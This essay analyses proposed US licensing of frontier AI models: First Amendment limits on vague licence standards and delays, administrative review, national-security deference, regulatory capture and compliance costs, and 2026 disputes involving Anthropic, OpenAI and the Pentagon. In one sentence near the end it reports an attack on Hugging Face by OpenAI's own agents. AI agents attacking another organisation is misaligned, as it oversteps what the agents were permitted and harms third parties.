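An ordinary refusal leaves test reports and staff memos on file. If the scientists recommended a licence and no document explains why their superiors disagreed, the decision may have come from outside the agency. It may also rest on intelligence that officials cannot put in an open file, and the applicant has little chance of finding out which.

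A condition on what a model says can be the plainest sign that a licence is being misused, because it appears in the licence itself. The government has a safety reason to require a model to refuse requests for instructions on making nerve gas, but not to require balanced answers about immigration or the last election.

### Limits on licences for speech

The First Amendment strongly protects applicants against vague standards when a licence controls speech. England's Printing Act of 1662 required a licence for anything in print and let an official suppress whatever seemed "heretical, seditious, schismatical, or offensive", as the Supreme Court noted in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Partly because of that history, American courts are more suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops expression before it occurs, than of a punishment afterwards.

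Birmingham's ordinance told the commission to refuse a parade permit if "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. The police arrested Shuttlesworth for marching without a permit on Good Friday, and the city convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a licence for speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Alabama's highest court had tried to save the ordinance by reading it as a traffic rule, but that reading came more than four years after the march, and nothing suggested that the city had ever applied the ordinance that way. An AI agency that refused a licence under a vague standard might likewise fail to save that standard by publishing sensible guidance years later.

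The broad standard in the example resembles one that the Supreme Court rejected in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988). The Cleveland suburb of Lakewood let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the Court noted that he could simply write "it is not in the public interest". The Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three.

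The majority worried less about refusals than about the effect on newspapers that wanted a permit. A newspaper that depended on street sales might endorse the mayor, or stop criticising him, and nobody could prove that the permit was the reason. The permits lasted only a year, so the mayor could judge a newspaper by what it had already printed when it applied again. A developer that needed a new licence for each model would be under similar pressure to support the president, or at least avoid criticism, whatever its own views.

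The Court also let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit. The same right would let the university consortium ask a judge to strike down a vague standard before its time on the supercomputer began to run out. But the right covers only rules closely connected to expression. The Court said building permit rules usually lack that connection, since they cover all kinds of building and are a clumsy way to censor anyone.

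A carefully written permit standard can survive a legal challenge, as *Thomas* shows. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana got some permits but not others. The city could refuse a permit only on 13 listed grounds, none of which concerned what anyone might say. It had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal in writing. The Court upheld the scheme unanimously.

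The group objected that the city "may" refuse a permit on these grounds but did not have to, so it could overlook a missing form for its friends. The Supreme Court agreed that such favouritism would be unconstitutional, but said that judges should deal with it if a pattern appeared. Waiting for a pattern may work for parks, which get a lot of applications, but frontier AI has few applicants, so a pattern would take much longer to appear. If an agency refused two of ten equally qualified developers at random, the chance of it refusing the only two government critics would be one in 45. With four developers, one critic and one refusal, the chance would be one in four, and no judge would infer much from that.

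### Deadlines and prompt review

The Supreme Court treats unlimited delay as a form of unlimited discretion. Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore theatre without sending it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the film would have got a licence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the law set no time limit for the board and did not ensure a prompt decision by a court.

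The Court required three safeguards. The censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove in court that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo. The court must then decide promptly. The justices cited as a model a New York law on obscene books that required a judge to hold a hearing within a day of the parties stating their cases and to rule within two days after the hearing.

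Maryland's experience with film censorship helps to explain the concern. In the one reported case that recorded timing, a film company waited four months for the first court's decision and six for its final victory on appeal. The state's highest court had overturned the censorship board in every reported case, so the censors were often wrong, and distributors lost time getting those decisions corrected.

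Ninety days would be hard to defend under *Freedman*. Three years after that decision, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the Supreme Court struck down Chicago's film licensing scheme, which let officials take 50 to 57 days before going to court. Judges might allow longer for AI, because testing a frontier model may take weeks while watching a film takes hours, but they would still expect officials to explain why they needed three months.

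A deadline also has to bind everyone whose approval the applicant needs. Dallas gave its police chief 30 days to license adult bookshops and similar businesses, but the fire, health and building departments had to approve the premises first, and they had no deadline. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the licensing requirement was unconstitutional for businesses engaged in protected speech. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake by giving the licensing agency 90 days but setting no deadline for the intelligence agencies' security check. The 2024 bill had a smaller gap of the same kind. Its 90 days would have started when the office accepted a developer's notice, so an official could have delayed the start by repeatedly finding the notice incomplete.

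The justices disagreed in *FW/PBS* about who should have to go to court. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three of them, thought the city did not have to, because it was checking an applicant's general qualifications and not the content of any film. She added that an applicant whose whole business depended on a licence had every reason to sue. That is probably true of a start-up with one product. But a university might drop the project instead, and a firm that expects to apply again next year may not want to antagonise the agency.

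Slow court review is easier to tolerate when the licensing standard is narrow. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado ordinance that listed eight reasons for refusing an adult business licence, such as unpaid taxes or a recent conviction, and normally required a decision within about 40 days. The Court held that ordinary court procedures were fast enough, because a judge could easily check whether a simple, objective rule had been applied correctly. An AI licence based on named tests with pass marks would be closer to Littleton's rules than to Maryland's, though it is much harder to check a test of a model's abilities than to check whether an applicant owes taxes.

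### Whether training or publishing a model is speech

All these protections depend on whether a licence to train or release a model restricts expression, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software, including by posting it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. Officials could refuse him a licence if they thought publication inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the government's standard was little better than no standard. The rules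 set a 90-day limit for decisions, but officials could avoid it by referring the application to the president, who had no deadline.

The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The *Bernstein* opinion is therefore not binding precedent, but it is a useful guide to how judges might think about an AI licence.

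*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the four states that the federal appeals court in Cincinnati covers. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code for a course he taught. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but noted that code also makes a computer do things. The government could therefore regulate code for reasons unrelated to the ideas it expresses, if the regulation served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. If developers cite these cases together, a court will probably follow *Junger*'s more cautious approach.

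Publishing a model's weights is like publishing code in some ways, since researchers share weights so that others can study and adapt them. But weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way people read source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued on this ground in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. His argument goes a little too far, because it would also exclude digital music files, which nobody can read but which plainly carry expression. A stronger argument is that people mostly download weights to run them, so a court would probably let the government restrict weights because of what they do.

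Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it does, largely because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that developers do not intend to say any particular thing through a model. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy made the related argument in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it.

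Courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question.

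Training a model is less like speech than the model's weights or answers are. A training run conveys no message to anyone, and an authority that applies a compute threshold need not know what the model will output. On this view, a licence to train is like a permit for a factory, even one that will make printing presses. The government would then need only a reasonable purpose, and applicants could not rely on *Lakewood* or *Freedman*.

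Developers can answer that the government may not evade the First Amendment by regulating what speakers need in order to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. Developers also choose the data and train the model to answer in some ways and not others, which resembles an editor's work. The Court protected similar choices by social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the protection would extend to choices a company left to an AI model.

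The conduct argument seems stronger for a licence that depends only on compute, security and tests for weapons risks. Such a licence would cover a large protein-design model as well as a chatbot, whereas Minnesota's tax singled out the press. The argument weakens once officials consider what the model will say about public affairs. A drafter cannot be sure which view the courts will take, but a standard like Chicago's, with listed grounds and a short deadline, would have a good chance of being upheld under either.

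### Punishing applicants for other speech

Even if training is conduct, the owner's political donations and public criticism are speech, and officials may not refuse a licence because of them. To win, the rival firm would have to show that its owner's politics were a substantial reason for the refusal. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have refused anyway. Officials could point to the biology result under the broad standard, but they would have no such defence under the narrow one, because the firm had passed every test.

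In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because she found that officials had probably acted to punish the company for publicly criticising the government. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because senior officials had attacked it in public. A licence refused quietly on technical grounds would be much harder to challenge.

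Officials may also try to hurt a critic through other companies they regulate. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, quotes the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". An AI agency would have similar power over cloud companies that needed its licence, and might hint that their applications would go better if they stopped renting chips to the universities.

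Such pressure is illegal but hard to prove. *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that the justices assumed the NRA's account was true because they were deciding only whether its lawsuit could go ahead. The NRA would still have needed evidence at a trial. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A cloud company would also have little reason to testify against the agency that licenses it.

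### The cost of waiting

Leads in AI have become much shorter since 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues put them at one to two years. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the top model on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 90-day review takes almost 13 weeks, so a model that led when its developer applied would usually have been overtaken before the agency decided.

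A developer that also needed the 2024 bill's second review and its appeal could have waited 270 days, more than five times the median lead. Even if the developer then won the right to release its model, few people might still have wanted it.

These figures overstate the harm in one respect, because companies also make money from models that are not the best, and a model can stay useful for a year or more. If every developer waited 90 days, they would also stay in roughly the same order. Unequal delay does the most damage. In the example, the friendly firm waited three weeks and the rival 90 days, a difference of almost ten weeks. That would have been long enough for the rival to lose a typical lead, even if the agency had eventually licensed it.

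Waiting for a licence to train can also leave a developer paying for idle chips. A developer that had rented 32,000 H100s at $2 an hour, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, would pay about $138 million during a 90-day wait for permission, as much as the run itself would cost. A large firm could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but a start-up that had rented them for a single project might run out of money.

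While universities wait for a licence, their time on a public supercomputer expires, their grants end, and the researchers who know the project take jobs elsewhere. The agency in the example never refused the consortium's application, so official statistics might list it as abandoned by the universities.

Delay can also be innocent. A new agency will have too few experts, and a hurried test may miss a dangerous ability. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that a proper safety review takes time, and that catching one catastrophic model is worth delaying many harmless ones. This justifies allowing enough time for the tests, but not letting an official extend the review indefinitely without saying what remains to be done.

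### Review under the Administrative Procedure Act

If the First Amendment does not apply, an applicant's main protection is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. It lets a court overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and given a sensible explanation. It must normally defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and it must explain any difference in how it treated similar cases.

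These rules would help the rival firm, but it might struggle to use them. Its best argument is that the agency licensed another firm with an identical file, but the rival may never see that file because the other firm will call it a trade secret. The court ordinarily looks only at the records behind the decision under review, and orders the agency to produce more only if the rival can already show signs of bad faith.

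An applicant who wins an appeal may still not get a licence. A court usually sends a faulty decision back to the agency, which can refuse again for a better reason. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasons for an order against the managers of a utility company. The commission reached the same result on new grounds, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. An AI agency could easily find new grounds under the broad standard, but under the narrow one, a judge who found that the applicant had passed the tests could order the agency to grant the licence.

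The APA also requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time, and lets an applicant sue over unreasonable delay. Courts weigh how long the agency has taken, whether Congress set a deadline, what harm the delay causes and what other work the agency would have to put aside. They often measure a reasonable time in months, and sometimes allow years. If the statute set no deadline, a suit over a 90-day wait would almost certainly fail.

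Even a deadline may not produce a quick decision. Congress gave the secretary of state 180 days to decide whether to remove a group from the list of foreign terrorist organisations. An Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, was still waiting for a decision in 2012, long after the deadline. A federal appeals court called the delay egregious and gave the secretary another four months. The court said it would set aside the group's designation if she missed the new deadline.

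One provision of the APA would tend to help leading firms. A company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity may carry on until the agency decides, but a newcomer has to wait. If a law licensed developers as organisations, a slow agency would hold back new companies while those already licensed kept working.

### National security and secret evidence

Courts are more reluctant to overrule the government when it says that national security is at stake. Judges usually lack the training to assess an intelligence report, they see only the case before them, and a mistake could be disastrous. The Constitution also gives the president much of the responsibility for defence and foreign affairs. These are sensible reasons for caution, but a dishonest official could take advantage of that caution by citing national security when refusing a licence.

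How much a court defers depends partly on the wording of the statute. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the head of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the national interest. The Court held that this wording ruled out review under the APA, though the employee could still argue that his dismissal was unconstitutional. If a licence depends on whether the secretary deems a model safe, a refusal might be almost as hard to challenge, whereas a judge would have more to review if the law required only that the model be safe.

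Congress can also remove APA review by choosing who decides. The APA does not cover the president, so a law that let him personally refuse a licence would leave developers mainly with constitutional claims. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from APA review, and the government used that kind of power against Anthropic in 2026.

Two Supreme Court cases suggest how judges would respond to evidence that a regulator had given a false reason for refusing a licence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), officials said they had added a citizenship question to the census to protect minority voters. Their own records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. The Court called the official reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, it had upheld restrictions on travel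 from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's hostile statements about Muslims, because national security was a plausible reason for the policy. Judges would probably treat a licence refusal on security grounds more like the travel restrictions.

Classified evidence makes it harder still for an applicant to respond. The government can show a secret report to the judge alone, so the applicant has to guess what it contains. Suppose the government claims in the report that one of the applicant's engineers has met foreign agents. The applicant might know that he was only visiting his mother, but it cannot say so without knowing the allegation.

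The best precedent for applicants is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it, but would not review the president's judgement about the risk.

Ralls won because the government was taking property that Ralls already owned. Someone who applies for a new licence has a weaker claim, since courts generally treat a government benefit as property only if the law limits officials' freedom to refuse it. Under the narrow standard, a developer that had passed the tests could argue that it was entitled to the licence and demand to see the unclassified evidence. It would not have that argument under the broad standard, and the agency might not have to show it anything.

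## How leading firms can shape a licence to keep rivals out

Fixed tests and pass marks make it hard for a hostile official to refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, but someone has to choose the tests. Most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. If those companies steer the choice, a licence can exclude their rivals even when officials apply it honestly.

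Economists call this regulatory capture, which means steering an agency towards the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that influence counts as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. A company can give self-interested advice that an agency is right to follow, so capture is hard to prove in any single case.

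### From lobbying to the test

The theory goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that a powerful industry has reason to seek limits on entry rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the benefit with existing firms. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. Consumers rarely stop such limits, because each loses too little to follow the issue, while a few producers have a lot at stake and can organise easily.

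An AI company could begin by lobbying for licence terms that suit its own way of working. Stigler gave an example from the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Protecting roads doesn't explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage on either route. Similarly, an AI company that sells access through its own servers might cite safety to justify security rules that no open-weight developer could meet.

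The agency would then need expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for advice, and that rapid change and concentrated resources make AI regulation especially prone to capture. The agency would also have to hire people from those companies, some of whom would expect to go back. Even without bribery, an engineer who has spent five years testing models at one company will naturally think of its methods as the proper ones.

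Those methods could then become the licence test. Suppose a leading firm recommends that applicants submit two years of records on how outsiders tried to misuse their earlier models. The agency would learn something useful from the records, and the firm already has them. A start-up founded last year could not produce them however safe its model was, and neither could a university that has never offered a model to the public.

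Licensing boards in ordinary occupations show how established practitioners can use a licence against rivals. *The Power of Licensing Boards*, from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such licences, notes that the law often requires almost every member of a board to practise the occupation. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, after dentists had complained, mainly about the low prices non-dentists charged. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that antitrust law applied to the board, because the state did not actively supervise it. Rivals would find it harder to challenge a federal AI agency this way, since antitrust law does not generally bind the US government.

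### How strong the general evidence is

Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates. But his statistics were basic, as he admitted, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Much of the regulation he described, including the entry controls on airlines and trucking, also disappeared within about 15 years, which should not have happened if industries controlled their regulators as firmly as he suggested.

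Sam Peltzman, who helped to develop the theory, offers a more cautious version in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). He thinks industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, but then play a large part in how an agency runs it. This version fits AI better than Stigler's original claim, because a leading firm may sincerely oppose a licensing law and still learn to benefit from it.

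Peltzman also saw how long such protection can last. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to open trucking and railways to more competition. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had it stopped because truckers and their union were lobbying in most members' districts. Four years later, when inflation was rising and a large railway had gone bankrupt, Ford made the same reform a priority as president. Congress had passed it by 1980. A licence that protects leading AI firms might likewise survive until the harm it does becomes obvious.

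Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, tested the theory on far more data. They counted the procedures, working days and fees a standard small company needed to start operating legally in the largest city of each of 85 countries in 1999. They used official sources and checked the results with local law firms. Canada required two procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. On average, countries required about ten, which took 47 working days.

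Djankov and his colleagues found that countries with more entry rules did not have better products, less pollution or fewer deaths from poisoning, as they should have if the rules protected the public. These countries did have more corruption and larger unofficial economies. After adjusting for national income, the researchers found that having ten fewer procedures was associated with a drop in corruption roughly equal to the difference between Italy and France. Countries with more representative governments and tighter limits on those in power regulated entry less.

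Djankov and colleagues treat these correlations with some caution. A country with dangerous products and weak courts might adopt more rules because it needs them, and still have worse results than a country with fewer problems. The findings held after accounting for press freedom and the quality of the courts, but the researchers could not rule out other differences. They also found no sign that companies were more profitable where entry was harder, which counts against the idea that established firms gain the most, though their profit figures were crude. They favour a "tollbooth" theory, in which officials create permits so that they can collect bribes, votes or donations for granting them.

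The study has a more basic limit for anyone drafting an AI law, because its standard company was exempt from industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones. Its data therefore can't show whether a safety licence for a dangerous industry works. They do suggest that officials can profit from a permit that brings the public no visible benefit. Many governments have since cut such procedures. Djankov's later survey, also titled *The Regulation of Entry*, counts 193 reforms in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008.

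### Studies of influence over AI policy

Wei and his colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones AI companies were using. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials pay attention to, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of the information that reaches officials in nine. Officials' deference to prestigious companies and influence over the media each came up in seven.

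Most of these experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept rivals out. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The interviews show what informed people believed, but the counts do not measure how much any channel changed a law. The interviews also took place before Congress had any of the 2026 bills to consider.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a more alarming conclusion, calling capture an emergency after identifying 249 instances of 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles. However, the team had collected 25 of those articles as examples of capture, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of them but only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The two people who read each article initially agreed on exactly which mechanisms it showed in only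 21 cases, and settled the rest by discussion. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but as Birhane and colleagues say, it does not measure how much capture occurs. The most common argument they found companies and governments using was that regulation stifles innovation, which does not support licensing.

Federal agencies must invite public comments before they make most rules, and a company could flood an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture an agency. Their paper, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more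 research and legal sources.

Counting citations cannot show whose arguments the officials accepted, though. A licensing agency would also learn much from private meetings and confidential test results, which do not appear in public comments. A leading firm that wanted to influence a pass mark would probably use those meetings and results.

### The same bill for three developers

Leading firms can gain from a rule they did nothing to influence, because they can spread its fixed cost over a much larger budget than smaller rivals can. Suppose a licence requires 20 extra staff at $300,000 each, $2 million of outside testing and $4 million of additional security, for a total of $12 million a year.

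| Developer | Yearly AI budget | Licence bill | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm | $20 billion | $12 million | 0.06% |
| Start-up | $200 million | $12 million | 6% |
| University consortium | $20 million | $12 million | 60% |

The universities may be in an even worse position. If $14 million of their budget is time on a public supercomputer, they have only $6 million in cash to pay lawyers, and the bill would be twice that.

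A leading firm would probably pay more than $12 million, because it trains more models. Even if it paid ten times as much, the bill would take 0.6 per cent of its budget, a tenth of the percentage the start-up would pay. The firm might also gain more than it pays. If it keeps half of any additional sales as profit, it could recover $12 million by selling another $24 million a year, and it might easily gain that much in sales if one serious rival left the market.

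A high compute threshold greatly reduces this problem. The licence would add about 9 per cent to the $140 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, and a developer that can afford the chips for such a run can probably afford the legal work too. It would add 86 per cent to the $14 million cost of a run of 10^25 operations. The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $37 million in five years, the licence would add nearly a third to that cost.

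Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside technology companies websites used before and after enforcement of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, began in May 2018. Websites cut their use of these companies by about 15 per cent and were more likely to drop the smaller ones, so the market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR is not a licence and covers far more businesses than a frontier AI law would, so the effect of a licence may differ in size. But the GDPR does show that a rule can favour Google and Facebook even though neither wanted it.

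### Whether the public would get safety in return

Excluding some developers might be justified if it prevented a catastrophe, but Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues doubted that licensing would prevent one in their 2024 essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argued that such proposals often do not match the harm they are supposed to prevent. A licence needs technical standards and an agency able to apply them, and neither was ready. This also creates a risk of capture, because an agency without standards of its own will tend to borrow them from leading firms. It may end up certifying that applicants resemble those firms rather than that they are safe.

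The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to licensing even if the agency is competent. In 2023 they argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling and a government would eventually have to police a vast number of developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they added that restricting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. If most businesses rely on two models, a flaw in one can affect half the economy. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences.

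The argument that a licence is hard to enforce is weaker for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips and are hard to hide. A licence might therefore give people a few years before cheaper models reached the same ability, which could be valuable if they used the time to prepare. The argument for resilience is also stronger for software flaws, which engineers can repair in days, than for a new pathogen. If a single careless developer could cause a disaster, having more developers would increase the danger. That is a reason to license specific dangerous abilities, but it gives little support to a licence that harmless models also need.

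### What the companies have asked for

Leading firms that wanted a licence as a barrier would probably ask for one. Altman did in 2023, but the firms' requests since then have been more mixed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May 2026 it supported Illinois's Senate Bill 315, and on 9 September, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national safety rules, which need not include a licence. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and its own draft federal bill relies on outside assessments and court orders.

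The Illinois bill requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors. Shaw Local reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, and that OpenAI wanted a national standard focused on the "most capable" models. Requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, the non-profit group Secure AI and Senate Republicans helped shape the amendments. These delayed the effective deadline by a year, to 2028, and made clear that the bill created no civil liability, but they also added fees and disclosure duties for large developers. Anthropic had an interest in the rules it would have to follow, but the amended bill did not clearly favour it over smaller rivals.

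Start-up groups still objected. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for businesses with few or no lawyers. Those businesses would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, so this is a weak objection to the bill as written. His better argument was that $500 million would become a less impressive sum as the industry grew, and that companies adapting large models might count as frontier developers. The coalition does not speak only for small companies, since its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in some of the largest AI companies.

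TechNet, a trade group, worried that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, also objected to the licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act draft, saying they could put trade secrets at risk. Other critics feared that the draft would be too weak. Leaders of two labour unions called it a "giveaway to the AI industry", mainly because it would block state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

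Meta has resisted rules more openly. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and later that year it set up political funds to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Leading firms are spending money on both sides of the debate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund another political group, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules.

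Defenders of licensing can argue that companies would not work so hard to prevent regulation if they wanted a licence to protect them from competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, doctors and universities, might press a regulator to block products that compete with them. Someone who drafts a licence with only OpenAI and Google in mind could therefore overlook a profession that wants to use it to protect its own jobs.

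A firm that opposes regulation may still prefer strict rules for its rivals once it expects some law to pass. Peltzman's account predicts this, and OpenAI's shift from favouring voluntary cooperation to favouring mandatory national rules is consistent with it. The shift is equally consistent with sincere alarm, since it followed the Hugging Face attack by the company's own agents. The details of a company's proposals are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. Asking to exempt small developers would tend to help its rivals, while asking that everyone use tests it designed would not.

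Leaving the market alone would not guarantee competition either. In January 2025 the FTC's staff reported on partnerships in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that these could affect other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers. A start-up that cannot get chips is shut out as surely as one that cannot get a licence, but it can look for another supplier or investor, while a start-up refused a licence has no other agency to apply to.

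### Protection in exchange for loyalty

A government can protect a leading firm from competitors, and in return the firm could offer it cheap services, donations or favourable answers when voters ask a chatbot about the government's record. The firm could also refrain from criticising the government, which would be valuable if its criticism would influence people.

Stigler's theory explains the firm's side of this exchange, and the tollbooth theory explains the government's. Djankov and his colleagues call the two theories closely related because both concern gains that politics creates. They suggest that insecure dictators use such rules to reward friends and hurt opponents, and that elections restrain this. Elections are a weaker restraint on this use of AI licences if the favoured companies also supply much of the information voters rely on.

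Each exclusion can make the next one more attractive. Suppose licensed developers share $10 billion a year in profit equally. With five licences, each earns $2 billion. If the government refuses to renew three of them, the remaining two developers earn $5 billion each. Each then has more money to spend on pleasing the government, and $3 billion a year more to lose if the government turns against it. The government also has two companies to watch instead of five.

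A leading firm and the government can help each other without making an explicit deal. A friendly firm might lend engineers to the agency, which then adopts the firm's tests because those are the tests it knows best. The firm's executives might praise the government's AI policy and stop publishing research that embarrasses the government. Everyone involved could believe they were promoting safety, and an investigator would find only ordinary cooperation.

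There is no public evidence of such an exchange over an American AI licence, which does not yet exist. Companies' political donations are weak evidence, since donors may simply agree with a candidate. A favoured businessman can also lose his position quickly. Birhane and her colleagues note that Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. When the two men fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

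Universities would have little to offer in such an exchange. They cannot match a large company's donations, and their researchers publish findings that may embarrass both the government and the leading firms. If universities could not train large models, they would depend even more on companies for access to them. The agency would then lose some of its best independent advice and rely more on the firms it licenses.

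Several things could disrupt the exchange. A leading firm that lost out to another would have the money to sue and the knowledge to explain how a test had been rigged. A government may prefer several suppliers, so that no single company can dictate terms to it. A firm that ties itself closely to one president also risks punishment from the next. These restraints work best while several strong companies hold licences, so an early refusal would weaken the restraints as well as remove one developer.

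## How the United States controlled model releases without a licensing law in 2026

A government can offer companies protection in return for loyalty only if it controls something they need. The United States had no AI licensing law in 2026, but the Trump administration still controlled when two leading firms could release their newest models. It used export law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. Critics suspected that politics had influenced these decisions because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts.

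### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

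OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within about a day. Altman said the contract also addressed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected.

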